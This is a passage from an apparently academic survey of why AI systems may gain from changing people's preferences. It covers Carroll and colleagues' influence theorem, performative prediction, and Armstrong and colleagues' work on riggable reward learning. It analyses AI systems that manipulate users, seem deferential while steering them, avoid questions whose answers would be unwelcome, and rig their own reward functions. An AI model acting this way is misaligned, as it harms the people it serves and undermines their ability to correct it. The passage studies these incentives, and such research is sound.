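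Let r̄(π, *s*, θ) be the average reward per step in the long run if the AI follows policy π from state *s* and cognitive state θ, with each step judged by the person's preferences at that step. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*′ the state just after the change. The theorem's condition is that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, *s*′, θ_new) − max r̄(π_none, *s*₀, θ_old) > ε

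where the maximum is over all policies π_none that never cause the change. In words, the AI can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one. If so, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

In the proof, the AI takes a fixed number of steps to reach the right state and change the person, and these steps may go very badly. After that, it gets more reward per step, on average, than any policy that leaves the person alone. The early steps don't affect the long-run average, so the AI's total advantage eventually grows roughly in proportion to the horizon and at some point exceeds the initial loss.

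Strictly speaking, Bob does not meet the conditions, because he recovers as soon as the AI stops influencing him, but he would if his change were permanent. The long-run average score would then be 100 per step with influence and 10 without. The first video scores 110 less than doing nothing and each later one scores 90 more, so two later videos are enough to make up the loss. If Bob the conspiracy theorist scored each video at only 11, each later video would gain only 1, and influence would come out ahead once the horizon reached 112 steps, which a video site could reach with one user in a week.

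The theorem assumes that distant rewards count as much as immediate ones, which matters when the gain is small. Designers often discount later rewards. If rewards at each step count for 99% as much as those at the step before, a gain of 1 per step is worth at most 99 in total, which is less than the loss of 110. With the original gain of 90 per step, the same discount makes almost no difference. Discounting can therefore remove the incentive for slow influence with small gains, but not for influence that quickly makes people much easier to please.

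The theorem does not directly describe real people, who have more than two possible sets of preferences, change gradually and sometimes change back. But these differences don't obviously protect them. In the original example, Bob's preferences can change back, so the AI keeps showing him videos. The result depends mainly on the condition that some reachable preferences score higher than the present ones. It would be surprising if an AI with wide influence over someone's life could not reach any such preferences.

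### Why short horizons are not safe

If planning far ahead lets an AI gain from influencing what people want, designers might try to build systems that plan only a step or two ahead. Some researchers have recommended this, while others have found cases where short horizons cause influence or long ones prevent it. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

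The horizon limits what the AI can do. If changing someone's outlook takes 50 conversations, an AI that looks ahead only 10 will not discover in training that it can. The horizon also determines whether the gains from influence have time to outweigh the initial losses, as they did for Bob at the third step. Both effects are reasons to prefer short horizons. But influence can also have drawbacks that appear only later, and an AI with a short horizon ignores them.

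Their example of a delayed harm is clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks today than ordinary news, but it leaves users disillusioned with the site. Suppose a user who has normal trust in the site scores clickbait at 10 and news at 8, but scores everything at 2 after seeing one piece of clickbait. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows clickbait on the first day, because 10 is more than 8. Its total score over ten days is 10 + 9 × 2 = 28, when showing only news would have given 80. A recommender that plans two steps ahead shows news on the first day, because news followed by clickbait would total 18, while starting with clickbait would total at most 12. If it replans every day, it makes the same choice each time and never shows clickbait.

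The shortest horizon can produce influence that a longer one would avoid. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. But a longer horizon might let the system learn how to make its users addicted, which it could not have learned with one-step planning. Designers who adjust the horizon to remove one kind of influence may introduce another.

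There may not be a single safe range. In one DR-MDP from the paper's appendix, influence takes two steps and brings high reward at first, but the benefit fades. The table compares the totals.

| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Do nothing |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
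| 16 | 16 | 15 | Do nothing |

Influence is best only for horizons from 6 to 15. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which it is best for every odd horizon but no even one, though they don't expect to meet anything so contrived in practice. This case is consistent with Theorem 1 because influence and doing nothing yield the same reward in the long run, so neither gets permanently ahead.

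It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, without planning a sequence, by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. But the length of a session also depends on later videos, which the system chooses too. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version, it learns how long people watch when that version picks the rest of the session, and the new version improves on the last. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate predictions and a stable audience, this process converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. Real predictions are imperfect and real audiences change, so deployed systems may not fully converge. But a company could sincerely describe its recommender as short-sighted while training it to plan for a whole session.

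### An incentive that does not come from uncertainty

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every reward function the person could have and exactly how each action would change them. No real system knows this much. They suggest that one might gain this knowledge by studying many people, if people in the same cognitive state have the same preferences and respond to the AI in the same way. They count the assumption of full knowledge as a limitation but argue that it strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even without any uncertainty.

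The argument from changing preferences relies on uncertainty to keep the AI deferential. Bob's AI has a reason to influence him even though it has no uncertainty, so better learning wouldn't remove that reason. Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably remove it either. Suppose the AI isn't sure the first video will convert Bob, and will give up and do nothing if he keeps his original preferences. With a horizon of ten, a successful attempt earns 800, a failed one −10, and not trying 100. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 14% chance of success. With a horizon of 100, the threshold is just over 1%.

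Letting Bob decide would protect him, but the AI has no reason to let him. In the off-switch game, the robot gains by deferring because the person stops only the plans that are bad by a standard they both share. Here the original Bob would refuse the first video, and the AI knows that. Over ten steps, deferring to him would earn it 100 instead of 800. An AI that showed him the first video without asking could safely ask about the other nine, because he would approve every one, and the record of his answers would make it look very deferential.

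The conflict arises because the AI adds up the judgements Bob would make as his preferences change, while Bob judges by the preferences he has now. If the AI judged everything by his original preferences, it would leave him alone, but this approach doesn't work in general, as the paper shows with another example, about a would-be poet. Carroll and colleagues find serious faults in all eight objectives they compare.

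The real-time objective rewards an AI for moving people towards preferences that score higher, even if those preferences are harder to predict. Suppose Ann wants tea every morning and scores it at 7. Her robot could interest her in a tasting club, after which she would want tea or coffee at random each day, scoring the right drink at 20 and the wrong one at 4. The robot would average 12 just by guessing, so it gains by making her less predictable. It could then raise that to 20 by asking her every morning.

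In this case, Ann's changing tastes give the robot a lasting reason to ask her what she wants to drink. The first four premises hold, and the conclusion holds for drinks. But the robot decided what sort of drinker she would become, and it had no reason to ask her about that. If the fifth premise fails, an AI can defer to people every day about small things and still determine what they want.

### What it means for an AI to do nothing

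The definition of influence compares the AI with a policy of doing nothing, but many systems have no obvious way to do nothing. Unlike a household robot, which can stand still, a video site has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because they expect a site that ranks posts by upvotes to show it by default. They call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If clickbait were the default, a site that switched to ordinary news would count as influencing its users.

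It also gets harder to compare what people want with what they would have wanted without AI the longer they live with it. If Ann has relied on an assistant for ten years, there is no record of what she would want if she had never had one. Switching it off now wouldn't show this either, since losing it would change what she wants too.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the do-nothing policy is hard to define in practice, but they think it is still useful for theoretical analysis. They note that other researchers have tried to approximate it, for example when studying how much social networks amplify some kinds of content. They add that if doing nothing is especially hard to define for a system, its designers should be especially careful about influence. This advice is sensible, but designers would still have to work out what to measure.

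The objection weakens the argument about incentives less than it may seem to. Whichever policy we call doing nothing, the AI in Bob's example gets the highest total by making him a conspiracy theorist. Theorem 1 compares policies that change the person with policies that don't, and would still hold if the AI had some other way of leaving the person alone. The baseline mainly determines whether we call the result influence. It matters far more if designers want to measure or penalise a system's influence on people.

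Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP but argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, and that even asking people what they prefer helps to form their preferences. They measure an AI's influence against a reference that depends on the setting, such as a human tutor for an AI tutor, instead of against what would happen if the AI did nothing. The choice of reference can change whether the AI counts as having influenced someone. Suppose a girl who dislikes maths would come to enjoy it with a good human tutor. An AI tutor that leaves her dislike unchanged has influenced her relative to the human tutor, but not relative to doing nothing.

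A reference like this is easier to observe than a world without the AI, because researchers can watch human tutors at work. Someone must also decide which humans the AI should resemble. For a video site, these might include a newspaper editor, a librarian and a friend who sends links, and each would change what people want in a different way.

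## Making preferences predictable instead of learning them

An AI that predicts people badly can improve by learning more about them or by steering them, which means changing them so that they are easier to predict. The argument that people's changing preferences will keep an AI uncertain assumes that the AI goes on learning as people change. But if steering works better than learning, the AI has a reason to stop the changes that keep it uncertain.

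In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that social media already creates this incentive. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, quote his claim that the solution for a site that maximises clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than just show people what they like. The site can then show its users things they will probably click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* suggests that such systems may be contributing to polarisation in many countries. We would need evidence about real recommenders to know whether they do this, but we can examine the incentive without it.

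Suppose a news site has room for one story, and on each visit a user will click only on politics or only on sport, with equal probability. Even with a perfect model of her preferences, the site gets a click on only half of her visits. If it changed her preferences so that she picked politics 90% of the time, it could show her politics and get a click on 90% of them. So Russell is right that making users more predictable can increase clicks. But a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and gives the site no clicks, while one who clicks on whatever she sees gives it a click every time. Predictability helps the site only because it has to choose which story to show her.

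### Learning and steering in one equation

The incentive is clearer for a system whose only goal is accurate prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Designers usually train a predictive model on data from a fixed distribution and try to minimise its risk, which is its average loss on those data. If predictions are performative, the distribution depends on the model. Let D(M) be the distribution of people's behaviour once model M is in use. The performative risk of M is its average loss on the behaviour it brings about:

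PR(M) = Risk(M, D(M))

Now let M₀ be the model in use today. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the performative risk of a new model into two terms, as do Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field:

PR(M) = Risk(M, D(M₀)) + [Risk(M, D(M)) − Risk(M, D(M₀))]

The first term is how badly the new model predicts people as they are now, and learning reduces it. The term in brackets is how much the loss changes because the new model changes people. Steering makes this term negative. The equation holds for any M and M₀ because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity.

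A predictor that only learns chooses the model with the lowest first term. A predictor that minimises the whole sum could choose the same model, so the performative risk of its best choice can never be higher and may be lower. But to find that choice, it has to know how people would respond to models it has not yet used. A company could find this out by experimenting on its users.

Suppose Ann chooses coffee on half of all mornings and tea on the rest, and the robot can't observe anything that helps predict her choice. Count coffee as 1 and tea as 0, and let the robot's loss be the square of its error. Predicting 0.5 always gives a loss of 0.25, and any other prediction gives a higher average loss, so the robot can't do better by learning. But if it steers Ann into choosing coffee on 90% of mornings and predicts 0.9, its average loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

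| Prediction | Loss on Ann as she is now | Change due to steering | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, leaving Ann as she is | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, steering Ann to 90% coffee | 0.41 | −0.32 | 0.09 |

The steering model would perform terribly in a test on records of Ann's past choices, because it becomes accurate only after it has changed her. The example also depends on her choices being truly unpredictable. If she chose coffee whenever she slept badly, the robot could get well below 0.25 by learning how she had slept.

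A predictor can also steer people towards a forecast that was simply wrong. Shmueli and Tafti imagine a ride-sharing company that wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much its drivers will use the app while driving. Between making the predictions and checking them, the company can send each driver more or fewer notifications. With squared error, the expected loss is

noise + (average push + bias)² + variance of the model

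where the bias is the drivers' true average minus the average prediction. If the model predicts 6 uses a day when the truth is 4, the bias is −2. With a noise variance of 1 and a model trained on so much data that its own variance is negligible, the loss is 1 + 4 = 5. Pushing the drivers up by 2 uses a day cuts it to 1. The company's forecast has come true, and the roads are more dangerous. Shmueli and Tafti invented the scenario and do not offer it as evidence that any company has done this.

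### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Sometimes a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same mathematics can describe Ann's choices. Suppose she has a 70% chance of choosing coffee. Every morning the robot tells her how likely she is to choose it, and her probability rises by a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%.

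| Robot's forecast | Ann's actual probability of coffee | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A forecast of 70% would be best if it had no effect on Ann. Perdomo and colleagues would call the forecast of 75% performatively stable, because a robot retrained on the resulting data would make the same forecast again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them. An exaggerated forecast of 83% gives the lowest loss, because it pushes Ann closer to certainty and the robot gains more from that than it loses by being wrong about her.

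Retraining alone also changes how often Ann chooses coffee. If the robot first forecasts 70%, she chooses coffee 74% of the time. It then forecasts 74%, she chooses coffee 74.8% of the time, and with further retraining both figures settle at 75%. The robot never tries to steer her, but she drinks more coffee than she would have without its forecasts.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters most for reporting what they believe, as long as their reports don't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that if reports do affect the outcome, such rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) finds that the best-scoring report then generally differs from the forecaster's belief, often by more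 than 5 to 10% in simulations. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a scoring rule can be designed to make the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to one that is accurate after it has had its effect. The paper proves that no rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes. So a scoring rule might keep the robot nearly honest if Ann chooses between tea and coffee, but there is no such guarantee if juice is a third option.

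### Well-calibrated forecasts with a high performative risk

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that pass demanding tests of calibration, even when the forecasts influence people in abrupt and irregular ways. But these forecasts can be among the worst by performative risk, which is their average loss on the outcomes they help bring about.

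Perdomo's example amounts to an extremely suggestible Ann. Her actual probability of choosing coffee is one percentage point higher than the robot's forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is more than 50%. No single forecast is exactly right. But a robot that switches at random between 50% and a tiny fraction more is right on average, because Ann chooses coffee about 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% after the second. This robot passes any test that treats two nearly identical forecasts nearly alike.

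This robot's average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as that of any fixed forecast. A robot that tells Ann she will certainly have coffee is wrong only one day in a hundred, so its error is 0.01. Its error would be the same if it told her she would certainly have tea.

Perdomo concludes that calibration is not enough and that a good predictor should use its power to steer outcomes. That may be reasonable for predictions of heart disease, where doctors and patients agree on which outcome they want. It seems perverse for Ann's tastes. The predictor with the lowest performative risk has given Ann a preference when she had no settled one, and its score doesn't depend on which preference it gave her. Performative risk measures how well the predictor predicts, and Ann could be better off with the predictor that scores worst.

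### What limits the gain from steering

A predictor gains from steering only to the extent that it can change people. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause with any model available to it. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Once its model has affected people's data, a firm that only learns has an expected loss at most 4LP above the lowest possible. For squared error on choices counted as 0 or 1, L is at most 2, so a firm that could change people's choices by only 0.01 on average could reduce its expected loss by at most 0.08 through steering.

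In the market model that Hardt and colleagues study, firms have less power if people have good alternatives, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can end up with no power. Personalisation gives a firm more power. The model is about people who adapt to a platform's rules, such as video makers trying to rank higher, so it may not apply to people's tastes. If it does, a robot that has shopped and cooked for Ann for twenty years is worrying, because it can personalise everything and would be hard for her to replace.

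A system may also have an incentive to steer and never discover it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests for this with a learner that has to predict two random numbers, both zero on average. Predicting zero for both is best within a single round, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second number stops the first from varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero loses 2 per round on average, while predicting just over 0.5 for the second loses about 1.25.

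Ordinary training, which adjusts the learner after each error, almost always produced honest predictions, because the adjustments reflect the immediate penalty of 0.25 and not the later benefit. Krueger and colleagues then trained populations of learners, repeatedly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often came to make the dishonest prediction, although the measure of success was the same. So to tell whether a system will steer, designers need to know how it is trained as well as its objective.

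### Stopping the drift

So far, Ann's probabilities have changed only because of the robot. If her preferences also drift, the robot could gain by keeping them fixed. Suppose the strength she prefers for her tea drifts in random nightly steps, as her preference for tea over coffee did earlier, with the same step variance of 0.01 and error variance of 1. The robot brews the tea before she rates it and loses the square of the difference between its estimate and the strength she actually prefers.

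The robot's average loss settles at 0.105 a day, according to the formula for random steps. The table shows how much different changes would reduce it.

| Change | Long-run loss per day |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Halve the error variance of Ann's ratings | 0.076 |
| Halve the variance of her nightly steps | 0.073 |
| Observe her taste perfectly | 0.01 |
| Stop her taste from drifting | Falls towards 0 |

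Small improvements in observation and small reductions in drift are worth about the same, but eliminating drift helps more in the long run than perfect observation. Even with perfect observation, the robot has to brew the tea before it can observe last night's step in her taste, so it still loses 0.01 a day. If her taste stops drifting, the robot has no new steps to miss, and its daily loss falls to about 0.009 after 100 days and keeps shrinking, even with noisy ratings. After roughly a year, its total loss is also lower than with perfect observation.

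The robot could get below 0.01 without influencing Ann's taste if it learned to predict the steps. But as long as some part of them can't be predicted, stopping the drift will eventually work better than any improvement in learning.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes to influence Ann, since the robot may have to keep other teas out of the house and distract her whenever she mentions them. If it has no way to observe her better, stopping the drift is worthwhile in the long run as long as the effort adds less than 0.105 a day to its loss. If it can observe her perfectly without extra effort, the threshold falls to 0.01. Perfect observation therefore removes about 90% of the incentive to hold her taste still, which is a reason to welcome AI systems that are good at inferring what people want. But the robot's objective leaves out what Ann loses by never coming to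 like anything new.

Stopping the drift would also remove most of the robot's reason to defer. After 1,000 days, the typical error in its estimate would be about 0.03 instead of 0.31, so even a slight inconvenience from asking would usually outweigh the benefit. Even if the first four premises of the argument from changing preferences were all true of Ann before the robot arrived, the robot could still end up certain of what she wants.

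### Predictable, easy to satisfy or unchanged

An AI might gain from preferences that are predictable, easy to satisfy or unchanged, and warnings about influence often conflate the three. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* warns both that recommenders make people more predictable and that AI systems might make preferences easier to satisfy, but preferences can become one without becoming the other. Suppose Ann starts out wanting tea or coffee at random each day, and scores the right drink at 10 and the wrong one at 4. The table shows four ways she could end up.

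| Ann afterwards | Predictable | Easier to satisfy | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea every day and scores it at 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wants tea every day but scores it at only 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Chooses at random but scores either drink at 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Chooses at random, with the same scores as before | No | No | Yes |

The results on performative risk support a claim about predictability. A system that minimises prediction error would do equally well with either of the first two Anns, although the second gets almost nothing from her tea.

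Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares the reward an AI can earn from the changed person with what it could earn from the unchanged one, so it is about preferences that are easy to satisfy. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how little an AI might need to know to exploit this. In their model, a person's taste and each video are directions in a space of features such as genre. The person's rating of a video is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Each video moves the person's taste towards it if they like it and away from it if they don't.

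Suppose someone rates a video at 0.5, and each viewing moves their taste toward the video by a tenth of their current rating. If the site keeps recommending that video, the rating rises to 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.97 after twenty. The site only has to find something the person mildly likes and repeat it. Real people get bored, as Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge, so this strategy would probably work less well outside the model. But the example shows that an AI can come to satisfy someone almost perfectly after learning hardly anything about what they originally wanted.

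Dean and Morgenstern then study a different objective, which rewards the site for keeping the person's taste close to where it began. If the catalogue is varied enough, the site can mix its recommendations so that their effects on the person's taste roughly cancel out. The site first has to learn the person's taste, but every video it shows them to do so also changes that taste.

A simulation by Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, separates predictability from lack of change. It involves moving particles and no people. An agent with a limited field of view can enter an empty room or a room with two moving particles, which it can stop by tagging them. The simulation compares three objectives:

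- An agent that minimises surprise in what it sees often hides in the empty room.
- An agent that seeks information about the particles finds them and watches them, but lets them keep moving.
- An agent that tries to keep its beliefs about the world concentrated on the same few states finds the particles and stops them.

The second agent comes closest to what people hope for from an AI that learns their preferences. The third resembles the robot that stops Ann's drift. The first suggests that an AI could also improve its predictions by avoiding the people it finds hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that a recommender can become more accurate by driving such users away.

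Rhinehart and colleagues also note that an agent whose only goal is to be certain about the world has no reason to resist changes it can predict. If Ann always switches to tea in June, a robot that minimises prediction error can leave her alone, while a robot that tries to keep her preferences unchanged would have to interfere. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish designing a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. The first is often better, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

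### When people choose for themselves

An AI whose only goal is good outcomes for people can have a reason to make them predictable if it must guess what they want, but may gain nothing from this if they can choose for themselves. The original Ann wants tea or coffee at random. If the robot has to pour her drink before she says anything, its guess is worth 7 to her on average. Steering her to want coffee 90% of the time would raise this to 9.4, so the robot has a reason to steer her. But if both drinks are on the table and she pours her own, she gets 10 however predictable she is.

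In the off-switch game, too, the robot doesn't need to predict a perfectly rational person's decision to benefit from it. Making her more predictable could even make the expected outcome worse. In the earlier example where tea had an expected advantage of 0.1, letting Ann decide was worth 0.18 when the robot's uncertainty was 0.31. If the robot reduced the spread of her possible preferences to 0.1 without changing their average, letting her decide would be worth only 0.11, because she would less often have a strong preference to satisfy.

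Choosing usually takes time and attention, however. If that effort takes away 0.5 of the value for Ann, pouring her own drink is worth 9.5 to her. Steering her to 90% coffee still gains nothing, but steering her to 95% would make the robot's guess worth 9.7. The robot can gain no more from predictability than Ann loses by having to choose, so a designer who makes choosing easier also weakens the incentive to steer. The news site in Russell's argument would have no reason to make its user predictable if it could show her both stories. Real sites have millions of items and little space, so their users can never choose among all of them without effort.

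Letting Ann choose freely also doesn't remove the robot's other incentives to influence her. Even if she always poured her own drink, a robot whose only goal is accurate prediction would cut its loss from 0.25 to 0.09 by steering her. And a robot could double its reward by making her score her favourite drink at 20 instead of 10.

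## Agents that steer or refuse their own learning

An AI that is supposed to learn what people want can gain from controlling what it learns, even if it never changes anyone's preferences. It might ask whoever is most likely to give a convenient answer, or not ask at all. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when an agent has a reason to do this. Systems usually learn a reward function first and then act on it, but the agent in this paper does both at once, so its actions can affect what it learns.

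### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In the main example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and can ask either parent. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts the reward function R_B, and if the parent says "doctor", it adopts R_D. Success is easier in banking, so R_B yields a reward of 10 and R_D yields 1.

Whether asking a parent counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

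| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" if it asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

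A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine its result. It is unriggable if the agent can't change the expected result, and riggable if the agent can. In the last row, the child chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask.

To put this in symbols, let *h* be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, π its policy, μ the environment it is in, and ξ its prior over environments. A learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function at the end of a history, P(R | *h*, ρ). It is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and *h*

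P(R | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | *h*, ξ)

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

For unriggability, let e(*h*) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *h*. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history *h*ₘ, the sum

Σ_h P(*h* | *h*ₘ, π, ξ) × e(*h*)

is the same for every policy π. With two candidates, this means that the agent's expected final probability of R_B is the same whatever it does. A Bayesian's beliefs about ordinary facts always have this property.

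Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row of the table shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her makes R_B certain and asking him makes R_D certain, so no rule η can give R_B a single probability in that environment. The child can't exploit this, because it thinks the opposite answers are just as likely. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with medical trials, in which unriggable learning resembles a treatment that has no effect on average but may still help some patients and harm others, while uninfluenceable learning resembles a treatment that affects nobody.

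### Pointless questions and questions never asked

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated agents on a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south, and reaching either ends the episode. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and every move costs 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. Until then, the agent's rule gives each reward function a probability of one half.

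They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the agent with one that aims for whatever she would say. They trained both agents 1,000 times in each set-up with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In the table, "nominal" reward is what the first agent earns by its own rule, and "true" reward is what it earns by the mother's answer.

| Parents' answers | What the agent learns to do | Nominal reward | True reward | Comparison agent |
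|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the parents agree | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker". But its rule only counts answers it has heard, so it spends four extra moves on a pointless trip to hear her say it.

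In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". If it asked the father and then fetched the stethoscope, it would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks nobody, its reward function stays an even mixture of the two, and taking the money earns ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. So it takes the money without asking, which earns −0.1 under the correct reward function: no reward for the money, and a penalty of 0.1 for the move.

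In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents agree, it earns 5.2 on average. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the agent pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

The agent refuses to ask only when it can predict an unwelcome answer. Suppose the parents agree, and the agent thinks they will say "doctor" with probability *q*. Asking the father is worth 10(1 − *q*) + *q* − 0.3 = 9.7 − 9*q*, which is more than 4.9 only if *q* is below about 53%. So the agent asks when it has no idea of the answer, but not when it thinks "doctor" is slightly more likely than not. Making such an agent better at predicting people could therefore make it less likely to ask them.

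Designers could easily adopt the rule behind this behaviour, even though it may look like an obvious mistake for the agent to ignore what it knows about the parents. Any system that updates its reward function only when feedback arrives, and can predict that feedback, would be in much the same position.

### Choices that are worse by every candidate reward function

The pointless trip to the mother is worse than going straight to the money under both reward functions, because it only adds moves. Armstrong and colleagues say an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when it picks a policy even though another is guaranteed to do better under every reward function it might learn.

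They give a simpler example with the original child, whose mother would say "banker" and father "doctor". Asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking the father therefore scores higher under both, with 10 against 9 for the banker function and 1 against 0 for the doctor function. The child still asks the mother, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. It would do so for any penalty below 9.

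An agent with an unriggable learning process never does this. Its actions don't change the average reward function it expects to end up with, so if one policy is better than another according to every candidate reward function, it is also better according to that average, and the agent prefers it.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages, while the rule for choosing between them stays the same. The learning rule of a riggable agent therefore doesn't prevent this behaviour. Whether the agent sacrifices reward in this way depends on which reward functions it is learning about, and designers who want an AI to discover what people value don't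 know those in advance.

### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

Unriggability doesn't rule out manipulation, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it gets a reward if white wins when it plays black, or if black wins when it plays white. With or without the swap, the goal is a white victory half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

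An agent can also invent its own evidence. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes agents that randomise their preferences as a form of artificial learning when real learning is slow. When Ann was equally likely to want tea or coffee, her robot's guess was worth 7 to her on average, and the right drink was worth 10. If its learning rule let a coin toss settle what she wants, the robot could toss a coin, serve the winning drink and count it as worth 10, although the drink would still be worth only 7 to Ann on average. The robot would then have no uncertainty left and so no reason to ask her.

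Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if we allow enough possible environments. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. If the child expects each answer with equal probability, its observations are as likely as they would be with two independent parents, but a single fact, the ghost's opinion, now determines the answer.

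The two situations differ if the child finds a diary. The ghost's diary would change what the child expects from both parents equally, while the mother's would change only what it expects from her. If her diary raised the chance that she would say "banker" to 90%, asking her would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, against 5.5 for asking the father, and the process would become riggable. So learning that is unriggable only because the agent is ignorant will probably become riggable as the agent learns more about people.

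### Learning what a parent would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever someone wrote there an hour ago can't influence its goal. If its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. But if its goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if the agent had never been switched on, forging a message doesn't change the goal.

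In general, designers choose a fixed default policy π₀ and have the agent learn what the original process would have concluded if it had followed that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(*h* | π₀, μ) × P(R | *h*, ρ)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent actually does.

The comparison agent on the grid works this way. Its default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say if it did. When it already knows her answer, it doesn't need to visit her, and it can't avoid the answer "doctor" by staying away. When it doesn't know, it asks her even though the father is nearer, so it earns 5.0 instead of 5.2 in the third case.

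The repair worked partly because the default policy was a good one. Armstrong and colleagues defined the correct career as the one this policy would reveal, so the experiments couldn't show the repair choosing the wrong target. If the default had been to walk straight to the money without asking anyone, the agent's goal would have been the even mixture in every environment. The agent would then have taken the money whatever its parents said, and nobody could have corrected its learning process, even though that process would have been uninfluenceable.

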